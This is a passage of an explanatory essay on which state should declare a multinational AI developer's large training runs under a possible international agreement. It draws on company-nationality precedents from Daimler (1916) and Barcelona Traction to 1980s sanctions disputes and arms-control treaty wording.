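# Which State Must Declare the Training Runs of a Multinational AI Developer

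## Why a company in several countries is hard to assign to one state

A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Its size is usually stated in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI would require governments or companies to declare large training runs to an international body, much as governments now declare chemical plants and nuclear material. Under this declaration duty, they would give the body specified facts about the runs, at set times or before they start. Treaties bind the states that join them, known as states parties, so such an agreement needs a rule for deciding which state party answers for which run.

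A company is easy to assign to a state when its offices, staff, owners and machines are all in one country. But a developer can be incorporated in one country, be run from a second, do research in a third and rent computers in a fourth. A rule that assigns a company or an activity to a state is called an attribution rule, and the fact it relies on, such as the place of incorporation, is called a connecting factor. Lawyers have written such rules for companies for more than a century, for purposes as different as wartime seizure and tax.

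### What a declaration would contain

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out one detailed scheme. Organisations that own or use AI computing on a large scale (defined as thousands of AI chips running for several months) would declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. A declaration of use would include the model's weights (its trained parameters), the training data, the training code and supporting records such as intermediate results and the load on the hardware. Because much of this is a developer's most valuable property, inspectors would run their tests inside secured hardware that releases little more than a verdict on compliance.

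The inspectors would have to establish that each declared run took place as described and that no run was left out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method for the first task. When a data centre operator declares a run, an outside party with far less computing power repeats short segments of it, starting from saved copies of the partly trained model, and compares the results with the record. In that method the operator makes the declaration, while Baker and colleagues would also require one from the user. A cloud company can count chips and hours, but only the developer can describe the model and the data.

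A company could send all this directly to the international body rather than through its government, which is known as direct filing. Something similar already happens at the national level. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), developers of the most advanced models often report voluntarily to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test such models, and the British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

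Even with direct filing, the registry would need to know which state stands behind each company. A run missing from the register breaches the agreement only if someone had a duty to declare it. Some authority must also be able to compel a company that refuses to file, and an international body has no police or courts of its own to do this. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and firms, while a small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. States therefore have the means to extract the information that companies hold. Baker and colleagues add that when a violation comes to light, it may be unclear whether the cloud provider or its customer is at fault, and whether a government was behind it. They suggest that reporting duties could help to settle this,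 since a cloud provider or host government that should have noticed a violation and did not report it would itself fall under suspicion. That inference works only if the agreement already specifies who must report.

### How a corporate group is built

Large developers are usually groups of companies. The ultimate parent is the company that no other company controls. Subsidiaries are separate companies that another company owns or controls, and they are often formed under another country's law. Each subsidiary can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The parent directs the subsidiaries through corporate control, which is power held through shares, votes or management.

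A company can also work abroad through a branch, which has no legal existence separate from the company. *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Gestri, 1991) treats a company and its foreign branches as a single unit, so the state where the company was formed may also make rules for the branches. A foreign subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, is at first sight a national of the country where it was formed. Two laboratories on the same street, doing the same work for the same company, could therefore belong to different states if one is a branch and the other a subsidiary.

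Joint ventures make a company harder to assign to one state. Two groups that each own half of a company may both lack control of it, so the search for an ultimate parent stops at the venture itself. Cloud computing adds a greater difficulty, because a customer can rent machines abroad without forming a company, opening an office or buying equipment there. Its engineers send instructions over a network to machines that belong to someone else, perhaps in a building owned by a third company.

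A neighbouring question is which country's law an AI system should follow when it acts. For that purpose *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists the place where the system operates, the location of its servers, the jurisdiction of its developer or deployer, and the location of the people it affects. A model in training has no users yet, so the last of these is of little help here. The candidates for a training run are:

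- the place of incorporation, meaning the country under whose law the company exists;
- the headquarters, from which managers direct it;
- the owners, whether by share of the profits or by share of the votes;
- the research staff who design and supervise the run;
- the site of the computers;
- the owner of the computers, often a cloud company or a leasing company;
- the holder of the model weights, which a developer can copy to another country over a network.

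### Where the developers are

DeepMind is the clearest case of a large research laboratory outside its parent's country. It was founded in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and its headquarters are still there, according to Fortune (2025). It has around 2,000 staff in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Its legal ties to the UK are weaker than its location suggests. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 covers DeepMind Technologies Limited, a company formed in the UK whose ultimate parent is Alphabet Inc. of the United States. Other Alphabet companies employ all of its staff, and group companies recharged it £1,012 million for staff and related costs that year. Its revenue of £1,325 million came from selling research and development to the rest of the group.

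The company also does not appear to own the computers. Its information technology had cost £709,000 in total and had a book value of zero at the end of 2024. It reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating that year, an average of about 840 kilowatts. That is plausible for offices, but a cluster of several thousand AI chips needs several megawatts. The company's service contracts give control of the work to the group company that pays for it, which suggests that another part of Alphabet owns the weights of a finished model. Incorporation, headquarters and the place of research therefore point to Britain, while ownership points to the United States. The computers could be in either country or somewhere else.

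OpenAI's research abroad is smaller and more recent. Its head office is in San Francisco and its European headquarters is in Dublin. In February 2026 it announced that London would become its largest research centre outside San Francisco (Tech.eu, *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*, 2026). It then had about 30 researchers in London, who contributed to its coding assistant Codex and to the model GPT-5.2. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told City AM that London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research. By April OpenAI had around 200 people in the city across all roles, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*, and had just paused its main British data centre project. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) puts the UK company's staff costs at £258 million for an average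 of 110 people. Anyone drafting an attribution rule based on research staff would have to decide whether such a team is enough to give Britain a share in a run that managers in California direct, and whether to count heads, salaries or contributions.

Most of Anthropic's connecting factors point to the United States, but its owner is hard to identify in the sense a treaty would need. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its share offering, gives Delaware as the place of incorporation and San Francisco as the head office. A trust with no financial stake can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company set up by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to stockholders generally, through a single share with no economic rights. Another class of shares, mostly held by strategic business partners, carries economic rights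 but almost no votes. A rule based on ownership would have to specify whether economic rights or votes count and, if votes, whether it means those that elect most of the board or those on other matters.

Anthropic rents computing capacity from Google, Amazon and SpaceX, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, which cites a SpaceX prospectus for a contract worth $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment platform Augment, describes a further arrangement in which an investors' company created for the purpose borrows roughly $36 billion, buys chips designed by Google and leases them to Anthropic for training, in data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and elsewhere. Neither is a first-hand source, but the structure is common in equipment finance. Dividing design, ownership and use among several companies makes no difference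 to a registry as long as all of them are American, but the same lease with a foreign lender, or for a data centre abroad, would bring in another state.

Chinese and European companies are also spread across several countries. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has its head office in Hangzhou, but its ultimate parent is a holding company incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and its cloud business runs data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Germany as well as in China. Other Chinese developers have rented computers in Southeast Asia. Mistral AI is incorporated and headquartered in France, but its early backers included American venture capital firms, and in September 2025 the Dutch manufacturer ASML announced an investment of €1.3 billion for about 11% of the shares.

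A developer that rents computing power can choose among many host countries. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large connected data centres. Of these, 132 have AI chips. Those 132 are spread across 33 countries, 24 of which have the equipment for training. Foreign firms often run the data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and reports that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. Confirmed domestic operators accounted for 11%, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36%.

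### Making rules abroad and enforcing them

Two states can both have a good legal claim over the same data centre. The host state relies on territory, while the operator's home state relies on nationality, the principle that a state may make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could assert one of these claims over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. This includes the 54% on its own soil and 48% of the remaining 46%, or about 22% of world capacity, over which the host states also have a claim. The estimate is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing power and relies on public reports up to late 2024.

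A claim of this kind is a claim to make rules, which international law separates from the power to enforce them. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which followed a collision between a French and a Turkish ship on the high seas that killed Turkish nationals. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. However, the court left states wide discretion to apply their own laws to people, property and acts abroad. Gestri records a dispute over how wide that discretion is. The Italian jurist Benedetto Conforti held that a state may address commands to anyone, and that international law limits the state only when it tries to carry them out by force. Most writers disagree, and Gestri sides with them because governments regularly protest against rules that reach too far,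 even before anyone enforces them.

The United States tested these limits repeatedly during the Cold War. In the Fruehauf case, it ordered an American company to stop its French subsidiary from supplying truck trailers to China. Three French directors went to court in France, and the court appointed an administrator to take over the subsidiary and perform the contract. The United States then dropped the matter. In 1982, the United States forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France passed laws against complying with the ban, and several companies shipped the goods. The United States could not stop the shipments, but it denied those companies American exports.

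Training runs would be in a similar position. A state could order a company formed under its law to report what it computes abroad, and could fine the company or its managers at home if they refused. It could not send inspectors into the foreign data centre or seize records there without the host state's consent. The host state could do both, but the staff on site might not know what the customer was training. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a state's claim gives it actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

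### Declaration gaps and double declarations

An attribution rule can fail by leaving a declaration gap, in which no state has to declare a run. The connecting factor may point to a state that never joined the agreement, or to no state at all, as when the rule depends on a controlling parent and a joint venture has none. Two states parties may also apply the factor differently, so that each believes the other is responsible. Some gaps would be accidents of corporate history, but companies would create others deliberately, since they are apt to look for more permissive jurisdictions, as Chesterman notes.

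A double declaration occurs when two or more states declare the same run, so the registry may count it more than once. This can happen when a rule uses several connecting factors at once, for example if the host state declares what its data centres compute and the parent's state declares what its companies train. One declaration might give chips and hours under the cloud company's name, and the other a model and its FLOP under the developer's. Without a common reference number, the registry's staff could not easily tell whether the declarations described one run or two. They would still have two files to compare, which they would not have in the case of a declaration gap.

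## How companies acquired a nationality in law, 1916 to 2006

### An English company with German owners

In October 1914, less than three months after Britain went to war with Germany, Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain) sued the car maker Daimler for £5,605 over goods Daimler had bought before the war. Continental had been incorporated under English law in 1905 and had its registered office in London. It sold tyres made by a German company, which held 23,398 of Continental's 25,000 shares. German subjects held the rest, except for one share owned by the secretary, who was born in Germany and had become British in 1910. All the directors were German, and the only one living in England had left for Germany when war broke out. Daimler argued that paying Continental would be trading with the enemy, which was a crime.

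The lower courts ordered Daimler to pay Continental, reasoning that a company was a legal person separate from its shareholders and that one registered in England stayed English whoever owned it. In *Daimler Company, Limited v. Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), Limited* (1916), the House of Lords reversed that decision on a narrow ground. Because every director was an enemy, nobody, including the secretary, had authority to start the lawsuit. Lord Parker, with whom three other judges agreed, accepted that it was now "strictly speaking, unnecessary" to decide whether an English company could have an enemy character. He discussed the question anyway because of its general importance, and the case is remembered for that discussion.

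Parker reasoned by analogy with people, whose enemy status for trading purposes depended on residence, not nationality, so that a British subject who chose to live in Germany counted as an enemy. A company does not live anywhere, so Parker used control in place of residence. He rejected the place of registration because a company cannot move it, which makes it more like a birthplace than a home. An English company trading through agents in Britain or a friendly country was presumably a friend, but it became an enemy if those agents, or the people in actual control of its affairs, lived in an enemy country or took instructions from enemies.

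Lord Parker treated German shareholdings as evidence of who controlled a company, but did not hold that they made it German. If enemies held all but one of 25,000 shares, the company might have to prove that the remaining shareholder was acting independently. Lord Halsbury went further and treated the company as a partnership of Germans. He compared paying it to sending the enemy gold and pleading that the bag was made in England. Lords Shaw and Parmoor disagreed with both, and thought that a company registered and trading in England was not an enemy company.

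A control test depends on facts that a public register may not contain. Parker said that the case needed close investigation. Five days after the ruling, a member of Parliament asked the government to publish a list of all firms under enemy control, according to Hansard (1916), the record of parliamentary debates. The minister replied that the ruling did not necessarily affect every business already under supervision. British traders could commit a crime by dealing with an enemy-controlled company, but could not identify one from its registration. Parliament nevertheless wrote control into the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1939.

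### Incorporation, real seat and control

Under the incorporation test, a company belongs to the state under whose law its founders formed it. Anyone can check which state that is, and it rarely changes. The International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, notes that a company can normally change this nationality only by forming again in another state, which makes it a new legal person. The drawback is that founders may choose a state where the company will do no business.

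The real-seat test assigns a company to the state from which its directors and senior managers run it. French lawyers call this place the *siège social*. It is harder to fake than a registration because someone must manage the company there. But a board can meet in several countries, and a company with two headquarters has no obvious seat.

Under the control test, a company's nationality depends on who can appoint and dismiss its directors, usually the holders of most of the votes. But "control" is ambiguous. In the *Daimler* case, counsel for the tyre company distinguished control by the directors from control by a majority of votes. Only voting control differs much from the real seat. A later British judge, Lord Steyn, said that there was no general rule about what "controlled" meant and that its meaning depended on context. If a treaty used the word without defining it, each state party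 would have to supply its own definition.

### Barcelona Traction

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, gave the best-known judgment on the nationality of companies in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911 to develop an electricity system in Catalonia. It had three Canadian subsidiaries and several Spanish ones, and in 1936 the group supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. The Belgian government said that Belgian investors had owned most of the shares since a few years after the First World War, chiefly through a company, Sidro. Spain disputed this, partly because American nominees had held large blocks of shares during the Second World War.

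The company stopped paying interest on its bonds during the Spanish Civil War. After the war, the Spanish authorities refused it the foreign currency to resume payment on the bonds issued in sterling. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of these bonds asked a court in the town of Reus to declare the company bankrupt, which it did three days later. Officials seized the group's assets and dismissed its principal managers. The trustees in bankruptcy then obtained decisions that cancelled the subsidiaries' shares held outside Spain, created new ones, and moved the head offices of two Canadian subsidiaries from Toronto to Barcelona. In 1952 a new Spanish company bought the subsidiaries at auction. It took over the bond debt and, according to Belgium, paid about $250,000 in cash.

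Canada protested to Spain in a series of notes from 1948 to 1952, approached it less formally until 1955, and then stopped. Belgium sued Spain in 1958, withdrew the case to negotiate, and sued again in 1962. It claimed on behalf of the Belgian shareholders, not the company. It asked the Court to hold Spain responsible for their losses and to award $78 million plus interest and costs. The $78 million was 88% of Belgium's estimate of the group's net value in 1948, and 88% was the share of the company that it said Belgians owned.

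Belgium based its claim on diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up its national's case against another state that has unlawfully injured that national. The Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one, without ruling on whether Spain had acted unlawfully. It reasoned that national law creates companies and separates them from their shareholders. A wrong done to a company may cost its shareholders money, but it infringes only the company's rights. Shareholders have rights of their own, such as the right to vote and to receive a declared dividend, but Belgium had not relied on those. So only the company's own state could bring the claim.

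The Court then had to decide which state that was. Under the traditional rule, it was the state under whose law the company was formed and in whose territory it had its registered office. The judges acknowledged that some governments would protect a company only if it also had a seat or centre of control in their territory, or if their nationals owned a substantial share of it. They found that no absolute test of a "genuine connection" was generally accepted. The company's connections to Canada were strong in any case. It had been under Canadian law for more than fifty years, kept its accounts and share registers there, had held board meetings there for many years and appeared in the Canadian tax records.

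The judges also had practical reasons for not letting the shareholders' states bring claims. If a state could claim on behalf of its shareholders, an owner of 1% of the shares would have as much right to protection as an owner of 90%. The shares of international companies are scattered and often change hands, so many governments might bring competing claims. A state that had agreed compensation with the company's government could then face a second claim over the same facts. The Court did not think this result unfair, because people who form a company abroad usually do it for tax or other advantages and can be expected to accept the risks.

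Belgium replied that Canada had given up, so only Belgium could hold Spain to account. The Court answered that diplomatic protection is a right, which a state may use or not for its own political reasons. Canada still had that right, and nothing in law prevented it from acting.

The International Court of Justice also considered lifting or piercing the corporate veil, which means disregarding a company's separate personality to reach the people behind it. It accepted that national courts do this to stop fraud, protect creditors and buyers, and prevent the evasion of legal obligations, and that international law could in principle allow the same. However, it declined to draw on the wartime treatment of enemy-owned companies, which it regarded as economic warfare with its own rules. It then considered whether the shareholders' state might act if the company had ceased to exist or if the company's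 own state lacked the capacity to act for it. Neither situation fitted the facts. Barcelona Traction had lost its business but still existed in law.

The Court left two questions open. Some lawyers argued that the shareholders' state could step in when a company had been harmed by its own state, but the Court gave no opinion on this because Spain was not the company's state. It also did not have to decide what happens when a company is registered in one state but has all its real ties to another. Belgium and Spain both accepted that Barcelona Traction was Canadian, and Judges Petrén and Onyeama added in a declaration that the question of a genuine connection therefore did not arise.

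### A right to protect and a duty to report

Much of the Court's reasoning in Barcelona Traction does not apply to a declaration duty, because the case concerned who may bring a claim for a company, not who must report on one. Canada broke no rule when it stopped protesting, and the loss fell on the company and its shareholders. A state that fails to declare a training run, however, deprives all the other state parties of information they joined the agreement to obtain. The Court itself warned against equating a right with an obligation, and it used the distinction to explain why Canada's silence left no gap in the law, but the same silence under a declaration duty would leave one.

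The Court's fear of competing claims also has less force for training runs. A state can have to pay twice or reopen a settlement when two governments demand money for the same injury, but a run declared by two governments is only a duplicate declaration. Fairness is also a different matter, because the shareholders of a company formed in a convenient country bear the loss themselves if its government will not help them, while other countries bear the consequences if a developer picks a country because its government asks few questions.

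Other parts of the judgment are more useful. Incorporation usually identifies a single state, without an inquiry into who controls the company. The Court accepted that the corporate veil may be lifted to prevent the evasion of legal obligations, which would give the drafters of an AI agreement some authority for disregarding a shell company set up to avoid a declaration. The Court also noted that states could protect shareholders by treaty where the general rule did not, and that many were doing so. The parties to an AI agreement could likewise choose ownership, headquarters or any other factor to link a company to a state. The 1970 rule matters mainly because lawyers are likely to turn to it if an agreement refers to a state's "nationals" or "companies" without defining them.

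### American orders to foreign subsidiaries

By then, the United States had been applying the control test for two decades. Its regulations for the embargo on China bound all "persons subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". According to Gestri, this covered American citizens anywhere, everyone in the United States, organisations formed under American law or with their principal place of business there, and any organisation that such persons owned or controlled, even indirectly. An organisation could therefore be covered through incorporation, seat or control alone. The government claimed similar jurisdiction over foreign subsidiaries in its measures against Cuba, Rhodesia, Uganda and Iran.

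The Fruehauf case arose under this embargo. A French subsidiary, majority-owned by American shareholders linked to the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit, had agreed to sell the French truck maker Berliet truck trailers bound for China. The American government threatened both parent and subsidiary with civil and criminal penalties, while Berliet refused to cancel the sale and threatened to sue.

The French directors who went to court were a minority on the board. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a case summary for law students, the commercial court found that Berliet accounted for 40% of the subsidiary's export business, that cancellation would expose the subsidiary to damages of more than five million francs, and that over 600 French employees would lose their jobs if it collapsed. The parent appealed against the appointment of an administrator, but the Paris Court of Appeal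 upheld it in 1965, and the US government gave up. The French judges did not need to argue about whether an American-owned company was American, because they could take control from its American owners for as long as the contract required.

The pipeline dispute of 1982 was much larger. After the Polish government imposed martial law, the United States at first barred only American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline, which was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 22 June it extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries, to re-exports of equipment with American components, and to equipment that foreign companies made with American technology. The ban could therefore cover a European manufacturer with no American shareholders if it made equipment under an American licence. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the German firm AEG-Kanis had a contract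 worth $265 million and that losing it might bankrupt the firm's parent company.

Peter Rees, the British minister for trade, told the House of Commons that the government had made its order against compliance with the sanctions on 30 June (Hansard, 1982). It used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which allows ministers to forbid compliance with foreign trade measures. France ordered the French subsidiary of the Texas company Dresser Industries to make and ship compressors, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), an American policy paper in favour of the sanctions. The subsidiary was now under contradictory orders from the American and French governments, and it obeyed the French government because it was in France.

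The U.S. Department of Commerce retaliated by denying American exports to subsidiaries in France, Italy, West Germany and Britain (*International Trade Administration, Department of Commerce Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries*, 1982). It also barred exports to Creusot-Loire, a French company, for its part in the shipment from France. This pressure did not depend on the target's nationality, because the United States was only deciding who could receive exports from its own territory.

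The European Community sent a note of protest on 12 August. Its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) called the new rules "sweeping extensions" of American jurisdiction and unlawful under international law. In a passage quoted by Gestri, the note relied on Barcelona Traction. The Community conceded that the judgment concerned diplomatic protection, but maintained that it reflected a general principle, and that a subsidiary formed and registered in Europe was therefore not American for purposes of jurisdiction.

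That argument went further than the judgment, and European practice did not fully support it. In competition cases the European Commission and the European Court of Justice often treated a foreign parent and its European subsidiary as a single economic unit, which let them apply Community rules to the parent's conduct abroad. Sweden, then outside the Community, had included the foreign subsidiaries of Swedish companies in its 1979 ban on investment in South Africa, and Denmark passed a similar law. Gestri found it hard to say whether international law allowed exceptions to the rule that subsidiaries are legally separate from their parents. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic seem to have disregarded that separation when it suited their policy and objected when other governments did the same.

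In September 1982, the District Court at The Hague ruled on the question in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*. Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to supply equipment for the pipeline but withheld it because of the ban. The court considered whether the ban could rest on the company's nationality, the protection of American security or effects felt in the United States. It found no basis for the ban in international law and ordered Sensor to perform the contract. It held that Sensor was Dutch because it was formed under Dutch law and had both its registered office and its real centre of administration in the Netherlands. The court rejected foreign control as a test of nationality, but it did not have to choose between incorporation and real seat because both pointed to the Netherlands. President Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in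 November 1982, when he announced an understanding with allied governments on trade with the Soviet Union.

All these orders required a subsidiary to break a contract, which harmed workers and exporters in the host country. An order to report the size of a training run would do far less damage, and a host government might not mind it. But the British Act of 1980 also allows ministers to forbid companies to give documents and information to foreign authorities, so host states have thought about reporting too. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same disagreement over subsidiaries a few years later, and the United States has since based new export controls on a company's headquarters and parent.

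### Article 9 of the 2006 draft articles

The case that the Court did not have to decide, of a company registered in one state with its real ties in another, came before the International Law Commission when it drafted articles on diplomatic protection. The Commission's special rapporteur, the member in charge of the topic, urged it to adopt the plain rule that a company has the nationality of the state of incorporation, according to the record of a debate at the International Law Commission. The members took that as the general rule in Article 9 and added an exception. Another state replaces the state of incorporation if all of these conditions hold:

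- nationals of another state or states control the company;
- the company has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation;
- the seat of management and the financial control of the company are both in another state.

The state that has both the seat of management and the financial control then counts as the state of nationality. If the two are in different states, the company keeps the nationality of the state of incorporation, even if it is only registered there. The International Law Commission wanted a single protecting state in every case because, like the Court, it was concerned about competing claims. It justified the exception by observing that a state with only a tenuous link to a company will rarely protect it. The commentary does not specify how much business is "substantial" or what evidence establishes financial control.

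The drafters also considered requiring both incorporation and a registered office in the same state, as in the traditional rule. They left the office out of the final text because most states already require companies formed under their law to keep one, even if it is a sham. One speaker at the International Law Commission objected that companies are often formed in one state with a registered office in another, and thought the Commission was wrong to rule out dual nationality for them. The objection is serious for a declaration duty, because if a rule requires both factors in the same state, a company that has them in different states belongs to neither, and no state has to declare its training runs.

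Enabulele and Ewere (2013), in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*, criticise Article 9 from the other side. They read Barcelona Traction as making incorporation sufficient by itself, and argue against the exception. The draft articles are not a treaty, and a state that preferred incorporation as the only test could dispute the exception on those grounds.

The exception would rarely apply to AI developers. DeepMind's British company would probably stay British, because its research in London is a substantial business activity. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Assuming it does little business there, it would count as Chinese if its financial control, like its head office, is in China. If investors in several countries share that control, the place of incorporation would determine its nationality. The Cayman Islands are a British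 territory, not a state, so the United Kingdom would have to answer for the company. A developer could keep the nationality of a lenient state of incorporation by placing its management and its financial control in different countries.

Article 10 also requires a company to have had the claiming state's nationality continuously from the date of the injury to the date of the claim. The Commission had in mind cases such as that of the Canadian company Loewen, which reorganised itself in the United States while its claim against the United States was pending. A large training run can last for months, and a developer could reorganise itself in another state before it ends. An attribution rule based on incorporation would therefore have to fix a date, such as the start of the run, and determine whether a later move transfers the duty to declare.

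## Jurisdiction or control in arms treaties, 1963 to 1993

Drafters of arms treaties wanted each state party to answer for private businesses as well as for its own armed forces. They usually defined that responsibility by geography, which mostly avoided the question of which state a company belongs to. The standard phrase is "jurisdiction or control". Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority, and control is its actual power, with or without a legal title. The phrase appears in treaties on nuclear tests, nuclear material, biological weapons and chemical weapons. In some provisions it applies to places, and in others to things or activities. The difference doesn't matter for a factory at home, but for a subsidiary abroad it can determine whether one state, two states or no state has a duty.

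### The wording of four treaties

The test-ban treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their nuclear material, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban whole classes of weapons and oblige states to stop private people and companies from making them. The reach of each duty depends on these words:

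| Provision | Wording | What "control" qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty, Article I.1 | explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control" | a place |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III.1 | activities in the state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere" | an activity |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" | unclear |
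| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I.2 | weapons that the state "owns or possesses", or "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control" | a place |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VI.2 | chemicals and plants "on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control" | a place |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII.1(a) | people and companies "on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction" | not mentioned |
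| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII.1(b) | banned activities "in any place under its control" | a place |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII.1(c) | banned activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality" | not mentioned |

If a company exploded a nuclear device in a foreign country that was party to the test-ban treaty, that country would have failed in its duty to prevent the test. The company's home state would have only the Article I.2 duty not to cause, encourage or take part in a test anywhere, which restricts the government's own conduct. In 1963 only governments had nuclear devices, so the negotiators had little reason to think about foreign subsidiaries.

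The Non-Proliferation Treaty extends further, because a state can control an activity without controlling the site. But the state itself must have that control. If a private company processes uranium through a foreign subsidiary it controls, its home government does not control the work merely because the parent company is one of its nationals. A government would find it harder to deny control if it gave the plant its instructions or ran it through a state agency.

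Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention is the most difficult to interpret. It lacks the words "carried out", so "under its control anywhere" could describe the places, the weapons or the work that the state must prohibit. It also mentions jurisdiction separately from territory without tying it to a place. On the nationality principle, a company's foreign branch arguably falls under its home state's jurisdiction. A foreign subsidiary would fall under the jurisdiction of the parent's state only if that state claimed authority over it. The United States made such claims and other governments rejected them, so Article IV, read literally, would give the United States a wider duty than the Netherlands.

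The negotiating history points to a narrower meaning of "anywhere". *Extra-Territoriality and Weapons Proliferation*, Dahlitz's article based on a March 1992 meeting of lawyers in Geneva, reports a claim that the socialist states proposed removing the territorial limits altogether. Other delegations reportedly refused because a state could not answer for unauthorised acts in places where it had neither jurisdiction nor control. If that account is right, "anywhere" covers work abroad that the state itself controls, but not the independent business of its companies. Dahlitz thought states had left such clauses ambiguous at least partly on purpose, because general international law gave them no firm rules to build on.

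The Chemical Weapons Convention assigns almost all duties by location. Article I.2 also covers weapons that a state owns or possesses elsewhere, but "owns" refers to state property, so the clause does not cover a private company's stock abroad. Article VI.2, the provision closest to a declaration duty, requires each state to submit listed chemicals and certain plants to verification based solely on where they are. Brazil must therefore declare a German-owned plant in Brazil, whether the owner runs it as a branch or as a subsidiary.

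### What it means to control a place

Lawyers generally take control of a place to mean a government's power over land outside its own territory. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives as examples occupied territory and military and government facilities abroad. According to the same analysis, places under a state's jurisdiction include its territory, ships and aircraft registered under its flag and, in certain cases, the territory of another state. Gestri, who wrote during the negotiations, noted that the draft did not define "any place under its control". He inferred that the phrase covered occupied territory and bases abroad, and pointed to similar wording in the test-ban treaty. Dahlitz reported in 1992 that no court had yet interpreted provisions of this kind.

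These examples leave out share ownership because the negotiators disagreed about it. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, they discussed a chemical agent developed by a company that was located in one state party and partly owned by another, and could not agree whether the part-owner "controlled" the agent. If a government's own shareholding did not settle the question, a private parent company's shareholding could hardly settle it for the parent's government. The drafters therefore attached "jurisdiction" and "control" to places, where the terms had fairly settled meanings, and dealt with state property separately through ownership and possession.

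The same document could also support a wider reading. It defines a place under a state's jurisdiction or control as one where the state exercises legal or physical control of the activities there. A state that can lawfully give orders to a parent company arguably has some legal control over what the subsidiary does in its factory. But all the document's examples of control are places where the state itself is present, and the wider reading would bring back the dispute that the drafters changed the wording to avoid.

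In an AI agreement, the wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention would assign a training run to the state where the computers are. The developer's engineers may direct every step from another country, but that does not put the data centre under their government's control. Runs on a cluster at a military base abroad would be assigned to the state that operates the base. If the drafters instead copied "carried out under its control anywhere" from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states could argue over whether a government controls runs abroad that it finances or directs. A government fund's minority stake in a foreign AI company would raise almost the same argument as the part-owned chemical company.

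A rule based on places can still require two states to declare the same thing. The Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the chemical weapons treaty in Geneva, intended this for foreign bases. Article III.1 of its *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (August 1992) requires a state to declare the location, quantity and inventory of the chemical weapons it owns. If it keeps them at a base in another state party, the host must also report that they are there, but is not expected to supply a full inventory.

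If one state abandoned weapons on another's territory, the Convention also gives both a duty to destroy them. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, each has the full obligation, even if the other refuses. Under more detailed rules, the state that left the weapons supplies the money and technical help, and the territorial state cooperates. An AI agreement could divide a declaration in a similar way, with the host state reporting the cluster and the developer's state describing the model. Those two reports would be harder for the registry to match than two reports on a stockpile at a known base.

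### Negotiations on companies abroad, 1990 to 1992

The chemical weapons negotiators directly considered whether a state should have to police its companies in other countries. In 1990, the chairman of the Conference's chemical weapons committee held consultations on "jurisdiction and control", a subject that delegations had last discussed in 1987. The committee annexed the chairman's summary to its report of August 1991, document CD/1108, which is reprinted in the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du désarmement* (1991). Delegations wanted complete and unambiguous obligations, but they did not want to take on duties that they could not fulfil. They generally accepted that a state has jurisdiction over every person and company on its territory. They disagreed about:

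- whether states should promise to "prohibit and prevent" private activities, or only to prohibit them or not to permit them;
- whether the article should keep a reference to control;
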